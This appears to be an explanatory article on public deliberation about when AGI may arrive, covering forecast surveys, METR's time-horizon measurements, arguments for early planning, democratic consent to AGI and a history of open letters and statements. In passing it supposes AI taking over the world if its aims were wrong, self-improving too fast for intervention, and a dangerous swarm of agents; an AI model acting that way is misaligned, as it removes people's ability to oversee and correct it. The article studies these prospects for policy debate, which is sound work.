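# Public deliberation about when artificial general intelligence may arrive and what it would do to society

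## What is public deliberation about AGI timelines?

Public deliberation about AGI timelines is organised discussion in which members of the public consider when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what society should do about the prospect. AGI means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Participants in a deliberation do more than survey respondents, because they receive information, hear opposing views, exchange reasons with one another and then reach a judgement.

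Most organised public discussion of AI has dealt with systems already in use. AGI is harder to present to a group of citizens, partly because people disagree about whether anyone has built it yet, and partly because the experts who would brief the group disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

### What counts as AGI

Some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% of respondents said AGI exists, and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it. The sample is too small to put much weight on the percentages, but the respondents disagreed this widely even though they were all given the same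 definition.

Transformative AI is a related term for AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, prefers to forecast this threshold because it matters most for planning. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see from the valley, which is real and worth preparing for, although they will struggle to say exactly when they entered it.

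The wording of a question can shift forecasts of AGI's arrival by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, part of the largest research series on the subject, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The combined forecast gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

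The answers to the two questions are 69 years apart, though the questions sound nearly the same. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ. They point out that respondents to the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the difficulties. Only the tasks question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

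The gap has narrowed but not closed. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the series, asked researchers the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast now reached a 50% chance in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations.

Definitions also change as people pass the results on. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), paraphrases the tasks question as machines doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than the one respondents were given. The forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", but their definition covered only cognitive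 tasks, and they were a different group from the academics in the AI Impacts survey. The gap between 2030 and 2042 is therefore partly due to differences in the question, not just disagreement about AI.

### What a timeline is

A forecaster who gives a single year, such as 2035, usually leaves out most of what they believe about when AGI will arrive. A full timeline is a probability distribution that spreads 100% of the forecaster's belief over all the years in which AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never does. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

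The AI Impacts figures come from distributions of this kind. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average crossed 50%. The curve behind "2047" also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, and a government that planned only for 2047 would overlook that chance. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for a fixed probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away.

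These curves rise quickly to a peak and then trail off over decades, because the event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed more or less indefinitely. Forethought uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI early. In the distribution he had published by early 2026 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord complains that a listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

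*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, presents a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress. Many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

In November 2026, people who follow AI closely abruptly shortened their AGI timelines, largely because of one report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's help with research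 accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the report on trust.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly define this researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

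The group first extrapolated several recent trends along a line or a curve, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and the productivity gains that staff report. Those extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group then took its existing computer model of AI progress and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median earlier, to February 2027. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of that model had given a less than 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now inferred. One could read this as updating the model on surprising evidence, or as a reason to doubt the model. The group lists possible explanations for the miss and says it could not reach strong conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks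 the shift is in the right direction but that some people are overdoing it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters"). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, months before METR's report, which included questions about timelines for a scenario of "rapid AI progress". Such surveys are easy to misread. In the institute's earlier *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say, by 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. This is a prediction about the panel's opinions, not a 23% chance that the scenario comes true,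 and the institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out the difference. The panellists also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that, in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famously hard set in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

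The panel also has a record of cautious forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. This doesn't mean the panel is wrong about AGI, since AI may take a long time to replace professionals even after it scores well on these tests.

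Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from anyone who registers. Forethought reports that the site's average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period, though the combined distribution is still very broad. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of someone with a long timeline. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

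Much of this argument relies on METR's measurement of AI "time horizons". METR gives people a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year and go from a working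 week to a working year in about 20 months.

It is unclear whether this means AI is approaching AGI. The tasks must be ones that someone can mark, and AI companies train their models most effectively on work that a computer can check. METR added some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even the AI Futures Project has doubts about the measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating a software engineer, or whether any finite number would.

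The sharpest criticism comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own staff's daily work. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after Naam adjusted for badly specified requests and faulty tools) and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates from the benchmark trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

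If that gap stays fixed, it means a delay of only about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at METR's latest rate. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If he is right about growth, the delay could be very long, though a few months of data from one company seem too little to settle the question.

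### Five activities that people call public debate

A small group of people makes these forecasts, and reading their exchanges online is not public deliberation. Several activities are called public debate, and they produce quite different results.

| Activity | Who takes part | What they learn first | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Anyone with a case to make: campaigners, researchers, company heads | Whatever led them to their view | Essays, open letters, demands |
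| Opinion polling | A sample meant to resemble the population | Usually nothing beyond the wording of the question | Percentages |
| Public consultation | Whoever chooses to answer an open invitation | The sponsor's document, if they read it | Written comments, and often an official summary |
| Stakeholder meetings | Organisations that the host invites, such as companies, unions and charities | Little that is new to them; they bring their own expertise | Stated positions, sometimes a joint text |
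| Public deliberation | Usually people whom organisers pick by lottery | Balanced briefings and opposing experts | Reasoned recommendations, or a measure of how opinions changed |

Organisers choose participants by lottery, which specialists call sortition, to correct for self-selection, since an open consultation on AGI will mostly attract people who already care about AGI. A deliberating group chosen this way is called a mini-public. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a mini-public's members as weighing in on a policy question on behalf of the wider population, which they typically resemble in traits such as gender, education and region. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and agrees on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample the same questions before and after discussion, usually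 alongside a control group that does not deliberate, and participants need not reach agreement.

After a weekend of briefings, the members know more than their neighbours do. Their conclusions therefore suggest what the public might think if it had time to learn about the subject, rather than what it thinks now. A poll is more useful to a politician who wants to know how voters will react next month.

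### Three questions to put to a public

Organisers could ask a panel on AI when AGI will arrive, how to govern the AI that people already use, or what to do about AGI while its arrival date is unknown. These questions need different kinds of evidence, but organisers can easily treat them as one.

When AGI will arrive is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it yet. People chosen by lottery have no evident advantage in forecasting it. Even AI researchers may not have one, since Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A panel can usefully learn how widely forecasts vary, but its vote on a date would add little to them.

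Deliberation on the governance of present-day AI covers questions such as whether an employer may let software screen job applicants. Panellists can try out these systems, and researchers can measure their effects. A panel may make excellent recommendations about them without addressing AGI.

What to do before AGI arrives depends on values as well as evidence. Forethought divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by American presidential term, giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A panel that accepted those numbers would still have to decide how much present benefit to give up for protection against early arrival, who should give it up, and how bad an outcome would have to be before a one-in-four chance of it was too high. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause within a few paragraphs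 of their forecast, but a reader could accept the forecast and reject the pause, or think arrival in 2027 unlikely and want the pause anyway.

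## Why plan for AGI before it arrives?

Some people who want to plan for AGI now argue that technologies become harder to change as they spread. Others argue that the public has a right to decide whether companies should build AGI at all, or that we won't know when it will arrive until it is too late to prepare. These arguments don't depend on one another. The case for waiting is that AGI may be decades away or may never come, and that people who plan later will know more about it.

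### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a new technology is hard to control both early and late in its development. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this argument to AI.

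One of Collingridge's examples was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the problems are obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. Parson adds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that an established technology also acquires supporters with an interest in keeping it as it is.

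Taken alone, the dilemma is as good a reason to give up as to plan early. Collingridge's way out was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. With that added, the argument for acting early on AGI runs like this:

1. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects well.
2. Once the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive.
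3. AGI is still at the early stage.
4. Some early decisions are cheap to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.
5. Society should therefore start making decisions about AGI now, and should prefer reversible ones.

AGI may already be leaving the early stage. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the signs of an inflexible technology that Collingridge drew from cases such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. These signs include long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The data centres where companies train frontier AI fit that description rather well.

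Croy raises a deeper problem with keeping decisions reversible. It costs money, because someone has to watch for errors and set aside resources to fix them. To decide how much to spend, planners need some idea of what might go wrong and how badly, and Collingridge's premise is that they have none. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. If planners really knew nothing, they would have no more reason to choose a reversible path than any other.

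Croy replies that people are rarely so ignorant. The electric car was also new in 1990, but people could foresee its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee the petrol car's. Where knowledge is scarce, he would have developers pursue several paths and ensure that some, though not necessarily all, are reversible.

AGI seems closer to the car of 1908 than to the electric car of 1990. Parson thinks experience since the 1970s has refuted the bleakest version of the dilemma, but the successes he cites mostly involve harm from a familiar source, such as a known pollutant, or systems like aviation, where engineers can build in layers of precaution. Regulators have struggled more when the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when one name covers a loose collection of capabilities, as he says "AI" does. Still, some possible effects of AGI, such as mass unemployment,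 are familiar, and planners can work on those now.

Acting early on poor information can backfire. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions that some early attempts to regulate cyber activities overreached. But waiting for better information can also fail. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which border closures and lockdowns work far better before the disease has spread, although officials know less about it then. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best evidence available, admitting what is uncertain, watching the results and revising the rules, a compromise that Parson would probably accept.

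Researchers can also try to reduce the ignorance directly. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests predicting, as early as possible, the different futures a technology might bring, including which regulations the people living in them would accept. A well-briefed citizens' panel could help by reporting which outcomes its members would tolerate, even if they cannot say which are likely.

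### Whether to permit AGI at all

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, start from a question that most discussions of AI safety skip: do the citizens of a democracy want anyone to build AGI? Lazar is a philosopher, and Pascal worked on AI and democracy policy in the Biden White House. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a democracy, people should jointly control choices that will profoundly change all their lives.
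2. AGI could disrupt economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention.
3. Building AGI is a choice, and a few people at very few companies are now making it.
4. Democratic publics should therefore decide whether anyone pursues AGI, and should do so before the companies have settled the matter for them.

Lazar and Pascal call this a "greenlight", in contrast to the "guardrails" that take up most of the public debate. Guardrails limit the harm from a project that is going ahead anyway. Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites the public to comment still decides which questions are open. They think that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that investment will determine its agenda however the company is organised.

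A public might reasonably refuse an AGI even if every expert had certified it as safe. Suppose engineers built an AGI that reliably did what people told it to. If it were better than people at governing, officials would be tempted to let it carry out policy, then choose policies, and eventually set society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal think democracy could end this way without any machine rebelling.

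The obvious objection is that people in free societies don't normally need permission to invent things. Parson describes the present rule as a presumption that research and technology may proceed unless society has strong, well-established reasons to stop them. Smartphones changed nearly everyone's life without any electorate approving them. If profound effects alone required a public decision, many inventions would have needed one.

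Lazar and Pascal can reply that the presumption makes sense when society can correct its mistakes afterwards, and that AGI might take that ability away. This seems right, but it means their argument depends on AGI being irreversible as well as important. They give reasons to fear that it would be, but they don't prove it.

Accepting that governments should intervene early doesn't settle who should decide. Parson would also set aside the usual presumption for some powerful technologies, but he would give more authority to expert bodies, which he concedes moves power away from democratic institutions.

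Experts have an obvious advantage on technical questions, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) acknowledges studies showing that the public has a poor grasp of how AI works. But the paper argues that much of the disagreement about AGI is over nontechnical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress tends to accelerate or level off. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't qualify someone to settle these questions, so Fisher and Severini want to broaden who counts as an expert. Their argument weakens AI researchers' claim to decide alone, but it doesn't show that a randomly chosen group would judge better.

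A public decision to reject AGI might also fail to stop it. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can stop a technology when they want to, but Parson cites it as a case where researchers easily got around clumsy attempts at a ban. Human cloning also never offered companies or armies the kind of advantage that AGI might. A democracy that rejected AGI would still have to worry about other countries developing it.

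Refusal also has drawbacks. In the later *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar describes liberal democratic institutions as already sliding into crises that reinforce one another. He thinks AI could leave authoritarians dominating the world by the end of the 2030s, or could be the best hope of escaping those crises.

### Planning for an uncertain date

Toby Ord's argument for early planning, in his essay for Forethought, doesn't depend on AGI being likely to come soon:

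1. AGI could arrive within a few years, in several decades or never, and present evidence cannot settle which.
2. The evidence probably won't settle it until AGI is almost here.
3. Most useful preparations take years.
4. A society that waits for certainty will therefore be left with rushed, blunt measures, so it should begin preparing now.

Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be wrong to carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts also consider that credible. Ord expects many government ministers to make this mistake with AGI by picking whichever credible date suits them. He recommends hedging by putting more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared then.

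Ord doesn't think everyone should drop slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value.

One objection to planning now is that the plans will be out of date when AGI arrives, and Ord supplies much of the evidence for it. If AGI comes in 2035, different politicians will be in power, a financial crash may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own. Ord responds by favouring plans that don't depend on such details. That helps, but some early work will still be wasted, and too much waste would weaken the case for planning early.

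### An illustrative calculation

Here is an example with invented numbers. AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, a 55% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. Preparation takes three years and costs *c*. If AGI arrives before society is ready, society loses *L*. The only warning comes one year before AGI arrives.

| What happens | Chance | Start now | Wait for the warning, then prepare anyway | Wait for the warning, then give up |
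|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within three years | 25% | *c* + *L* | *c* + *L* | *L* |
| AGI later | 55% | *c* | *c* + *L* | *L* |
| AGI never | 20% | *c* | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | *c* + 0.25*L* | 0.8*c* + 0.8*L* | 0.8*L* |

A society that starts preparing now spends *c* whatever happens, and still loses *L* if AGI arrives within three years. A society that waits has one year to do three years' work, so it is never ready. If it prepares anyway, its expected loss is 0.8*c* + 0.8*L*, compared with *c* + 0.25*L* for the society that starts now. Starting now therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *c* is less than 2.75*L*.

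That threshold is suspect, because nobody sensible would pay $2.75 to avoid losing a dollar. It assumes that a society that waits will pay the full price for preparation it cannot finish. If that society instead saw that it was too late and kept its money, its expected cost would be 0.8*L*, and starting now would be cheaper only if *c* were less than 0.55*L*.

If early plans have a probability *q* of proving useless, the cost of starting now rises by 0.55*qL*, because society would wrongly think it was ready if AGI arrived after year three. If preparation costs half as much as the loss (*c* = 0.5*L*), starting now costs 0.75*L* + 0.55*qL*. Waiting and then preparing anyway costs 1.2*L*, so starting now costs less if *q* is below about 0.82. Waiting and then giving up costs only 0.8*L*, so starting now costs less than that only if *q* is below about 0.09. The higher threshold therefore depends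 on assuming that people who wait will prepare anyway, even though giving up would cost less.

But the result depends most on how much notice a society gets if it waits. With three years' notice instead of one, waiting is better no matter how much preparation costs, because the society that waits would be ready in every case where an early starter would be, and it would spend nothing if AGI never came. At *c* = 0.5*L*, with plans that are sure to work, a society willing to give up does better by waiting if it has more than about an 18% chance of getting three years' notice when AGI arrives later.

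The abrupt shift in forecasts after METR's report suggests that the warning could come late, as Ord argues, though the report could itself be seen as the warning. If it was, and AGI is only a year or two away, a three-year programme started now will probably finish too late. Such a programme helps only if AGI arrives after year three, so very short timelines weaken the argument for slow preparations and strengthen it for quick ones.

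Public institutions in particular struggle to act quickly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls traditional deliberative processes ill-equipped for the pace and complexity of AI. If an assembly takes a year to organise and a legislature takes two more to act, the three years' warning in the example is about enough, but one year's warning would be too short to help.

The calculation also assumes that half-finished preparation is worth nothing, that finished preparation prevents the whole loss, and that preparing does no harm. Most of these assumptions are unrealistic. A government can usually spend a little, learn something and decide whether to continue, which lowers the amount at risk and favours an early start. Preparing could also do harm, as some of the objections below suggest.

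### Is AGI too vague to plan for?

Lindsay (2025) writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". Some people mean human-level intelligence and others mean a new form of superhuman life. Parson explains that when one name covers many different capabilities, people argue about the name and debate tends to polarise. Laws meant to regulate AGI may also cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and developers can avoid a poorly drawn legal definition by making small technical changes.

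Ord's comparison of AGI to a cloud is one answer, since hikers can rope themselves together without knowing exactly where the cloud begins. Planners can also avoid the term "AGI" and name the consequence that worries them. For example, a government could prepare for AI that has made half of all workers permanently unemployable, and decide in advance which unemployment figures would trigger its plan.

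Tying policy to AGI's effects works better for some purposes than for others. Income support can depend on unemployment figures, but a ban on AGI has to take effect before the consequences appear, so it needs a definition based on what a system can do or how a company built it. This makes the vagueness objection a bigger problem for Lazar and Pascal than for Ord, since the public would have to define AGI in order to refuse it.

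### Does planning make AGI seem inevitable?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, accused AI companies of manufacturing the belief that AGI is inevitable. In his account, company leaders warn that AGI is coming and could be catastrophic, which makes them look like the only people responsible enough to build it. The warning also helps justify enormous valuations for businesses that have yet to show they can support themselves. Belief in the prediction then draws money and researchers towards AGI and away from other kinds of AI, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

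O'Sullivan thinks the usual forecast of five to 20 years suits the companies. It puts AGI close enough to justify huge investment now, but far enough away that nobody has to account for it yet. He notes that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century. Meanwhile, the public stops asking whether anyone should build AGI, and anyone who calls for slowing down is told that China or a less careful company would get there first.

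Collingridge described a similar loop in energy policy. As Genus and Stirling explain, planners built power stations in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and the resulting growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. Fisher and Severini also find that believing in transformative AGI creates pressure to build it first.

Forecasts of AGI may be right even when the people making them profit from them, and many of the academics who take AGI seriously have no company to promote. The Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI has also shortened sharply, which fits poorly with the idea that AGI always stays the same distance away. Hype could explain some of that change, but probably not all of it.

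O'Sullivan's objection is strongest against a debate that covers only when AGI will arrive and how to adapt to it. Planning can also cover whether AGI will arrive at all and whether to build it. The calculation above gives a one-in-five chance that AGI never arrives, and Lazar and Pascal insist that building it is a choice. O'Sullivan says that whether to pursue AGI is a question of value that citizens should be able to decide, and that they don't need to understand an AI system's training algorithm to do so, just as voters don't need to understand engines to decide transport policy. Organisers who take him seriously would let a panel consider refusing AGI altogether. Even then, a government that publicly prepares for AGI may convince investors and rival countries that AGI is close, and careful wording can't entirely prevent that.

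### Harm that AI does now

O'Sullivan also complains that talk of AGI draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices dictate their movements, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who watch footage of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter it. He argues that governments have put their political energy elsewhere. He cites US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked), which placed its heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models, and the British taskforce on frontier AI, which concentrated on extreme and hypothetical risks.

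Lazar and Pascal agree that existing systems raise many more pressing concerns, including discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and they note that most of AI's present problems come from systems that fall short of expectations. But they want to discuss AGI now because the chance to influence it may disappear.

O'Sullivan's evidence shows that governments have paid attention to future systems, but not that they would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers. He acknowledges that one of his own examples, the EU's AI Act, is also meant to regulate present harms. Some measures, such as giving public inspectors access to AI companies, would serve both purposes. But a single citizens' assembly has limited time, and any hours it spends on AGI are unavailable for discussing software that already decides who gets a job interview.

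### Fear and bad law

Frightened people may accept laws they would otherwise reject. An essay in New Humanist warns that democracies alarmed by superintelligence might adopt emergency powers, suspend freedoms and regret it once the fear had passed. The investor Peter Thiel warned early on that fear-driven regulation could do more harm than good. The essay takes his concern seriously even though he has invested in AI companies.

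It proposes that lawmakers draft AI laws carefully, debate them in public, leave them open to challenge, limit their scope and make them reversible. The British and American governments set up their AI safety institutes without legislation, and critics have accused both of lacking transparency. The EU's AI Act does better, because elected representatives voted for it and it concentrates on high-risk uses. But it has no firm expiry dates that would force lawmakers to reconsider it.

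These tests are an argument for deliberating early. A legislature has much more time for public debate when the threat is years away than when experts say it is months away. Collingridge also recommended reversibility. The essay's advice is harder to reconcile with Parson's view that governments may have to over-control some technologies as a precaution and let expert bodies define what falls under the rules. He accepts that this raises questions of democratic legitimacy. He may have the stronger argument if the danger is real and close, which is one reason the date matters.

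### Do the dates change any decision?

Some campaigners for a pause in frontier AI development think debating timelines is largely a waste of effort. In their view, the risk has been too high and too close for years, so new forecasts don't change the right response. They say timeline talk frightens newcomers without giving them anything to do, and invites everyone else to quibble over the forecast. It can also lead someone to abandon a promising project that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for a faster one, and achieve less even in the short run. They argue that a policy that depends on every small change in the forecasts is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

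They are right about cheap precautions. In the example above, if preparation costs a tenth of the loss and is sure to work, starting now beats waiting and giving up as long as AGI has more than a 10% chance of arriving after year three. The forecast could change a lot without affecting that decision. If preparation costs half the loss, the chance has to be above 50%, and an ordinary revision to the forecast could change the decision.

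Pausing AI development would mean giving up benefits, and how much society gives up depends heavily on when AGI would arrive. A pause today could mean losing many years of useful and fairly harmless improvements in AI if AGI is 30 years away, but much less if it is two years away. People who are undecided about a pause therefore have good reason to ask when AGI is likely to arrive, though the answer may not matter to campaigners who have already decided that the risk is intolerable.

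## Who has led the public debate on AGI timelines so far?

People who build AI have been prominent at nearly every stage of the debate about when AGI will arrive. AI researchers and a few non-profits began the debate, mostly in private. It reached general politics through open letters, a widely read scenario and, in 2026, a series of alarms at the AI companies.

| Event | Who spoke | Date or probability given | What they asked for | Official response |
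|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute workshop, August 2017 | 22 invited experts | AGI in 0 to 80 years | More dialogue | None known |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others | None | Six months without training stronger models | No government imposed a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | None | Treat the risk as a global priority | Britain held a summit in November |
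| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Five forecasters and writers | 2027 as the most likely year | Argument, bets and rival scenarios | The US vice-president said he had read it |
| Meeting at the US Capitol, September 2025 | About 80 officials and experts | From this decade to 20 years, or too vague to date | Preparations that make sense on any timeline | Two members of Congress took part |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, scientists and celebrities | None of its own | A ban until there is scientific agreement and public support | No ban |
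| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Over 1,200 AI company employees | None reported | US help in building the means to slow down | President Trump opposed a slowdown |
| Dario Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | 6 to 12 months to a dangerous swarm of AI agents | Outside evaluators, then national and global coordination | Trump attacked the idea, then backed a voluntary accord |
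| Andy Burnham's statement, November 2026 | The British prime minister and the AI Security Institute | A possible sharp speed-up in 2027 | A G20 agreement on human control | A new cabinet committee |

### From a workshop to open letters

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technology, held its workshop in San Francisco because some researchers' timelines were getting shorter. Many participants put substantial probability on AGI within 25 years, and some on its arriving within five to ten years, between 2022 and 2027. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that the estimates of zero years came from people who thought that human civilisation already counted as a superintelligence, or that a primitive AGI already existed.

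The participants distrusted their own forecasts. They worried that people in a small field repeat one another's estimates until a single opinion looks like a consensus. They also worried, years before O'Sullivan did, that forecasts could make AGI seem inevitable. They disagreed about whether slower development would be safer. One argument for speed was that an AGI built later would run on more powerful hardware, so it might improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene.

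Several of the 22 later shaped the public debate. Katja Grace leads the surveys of AI researchers that produced the 2047 forecast. Tom Brown, then at Google, later co-founded Anthropic. Anthony Aguirre and Richard Mallah came from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the pause letter in March 2023.

That letter's signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. They wanted governments to step in if the companies refused. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had signed the letter but started his own AI company that year (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

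Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It committed signatories to so little that people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed. That November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The statement may have helped prompt these steps, but ChatGPT had already brought AI to ministers' attention.

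### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* put a date at the centre of the debate and was meant to be argued with. Critics can do little with a bare forecast such as "a 50% chance by 2030", but a month-by-month story contains hundreds of claims, any of which they can challenge. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading company keeps racing and one in which it slows down. It also offered prizes for rival scenarios and invited bets from sceptics.

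Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that nearly a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. By then, they had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if, in April 2028, the scenario looks as accurate as an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, and will collect $100 if it doesn't. Most of the other offers depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, and Kokotajlo and colleagues asked for bets on something else.

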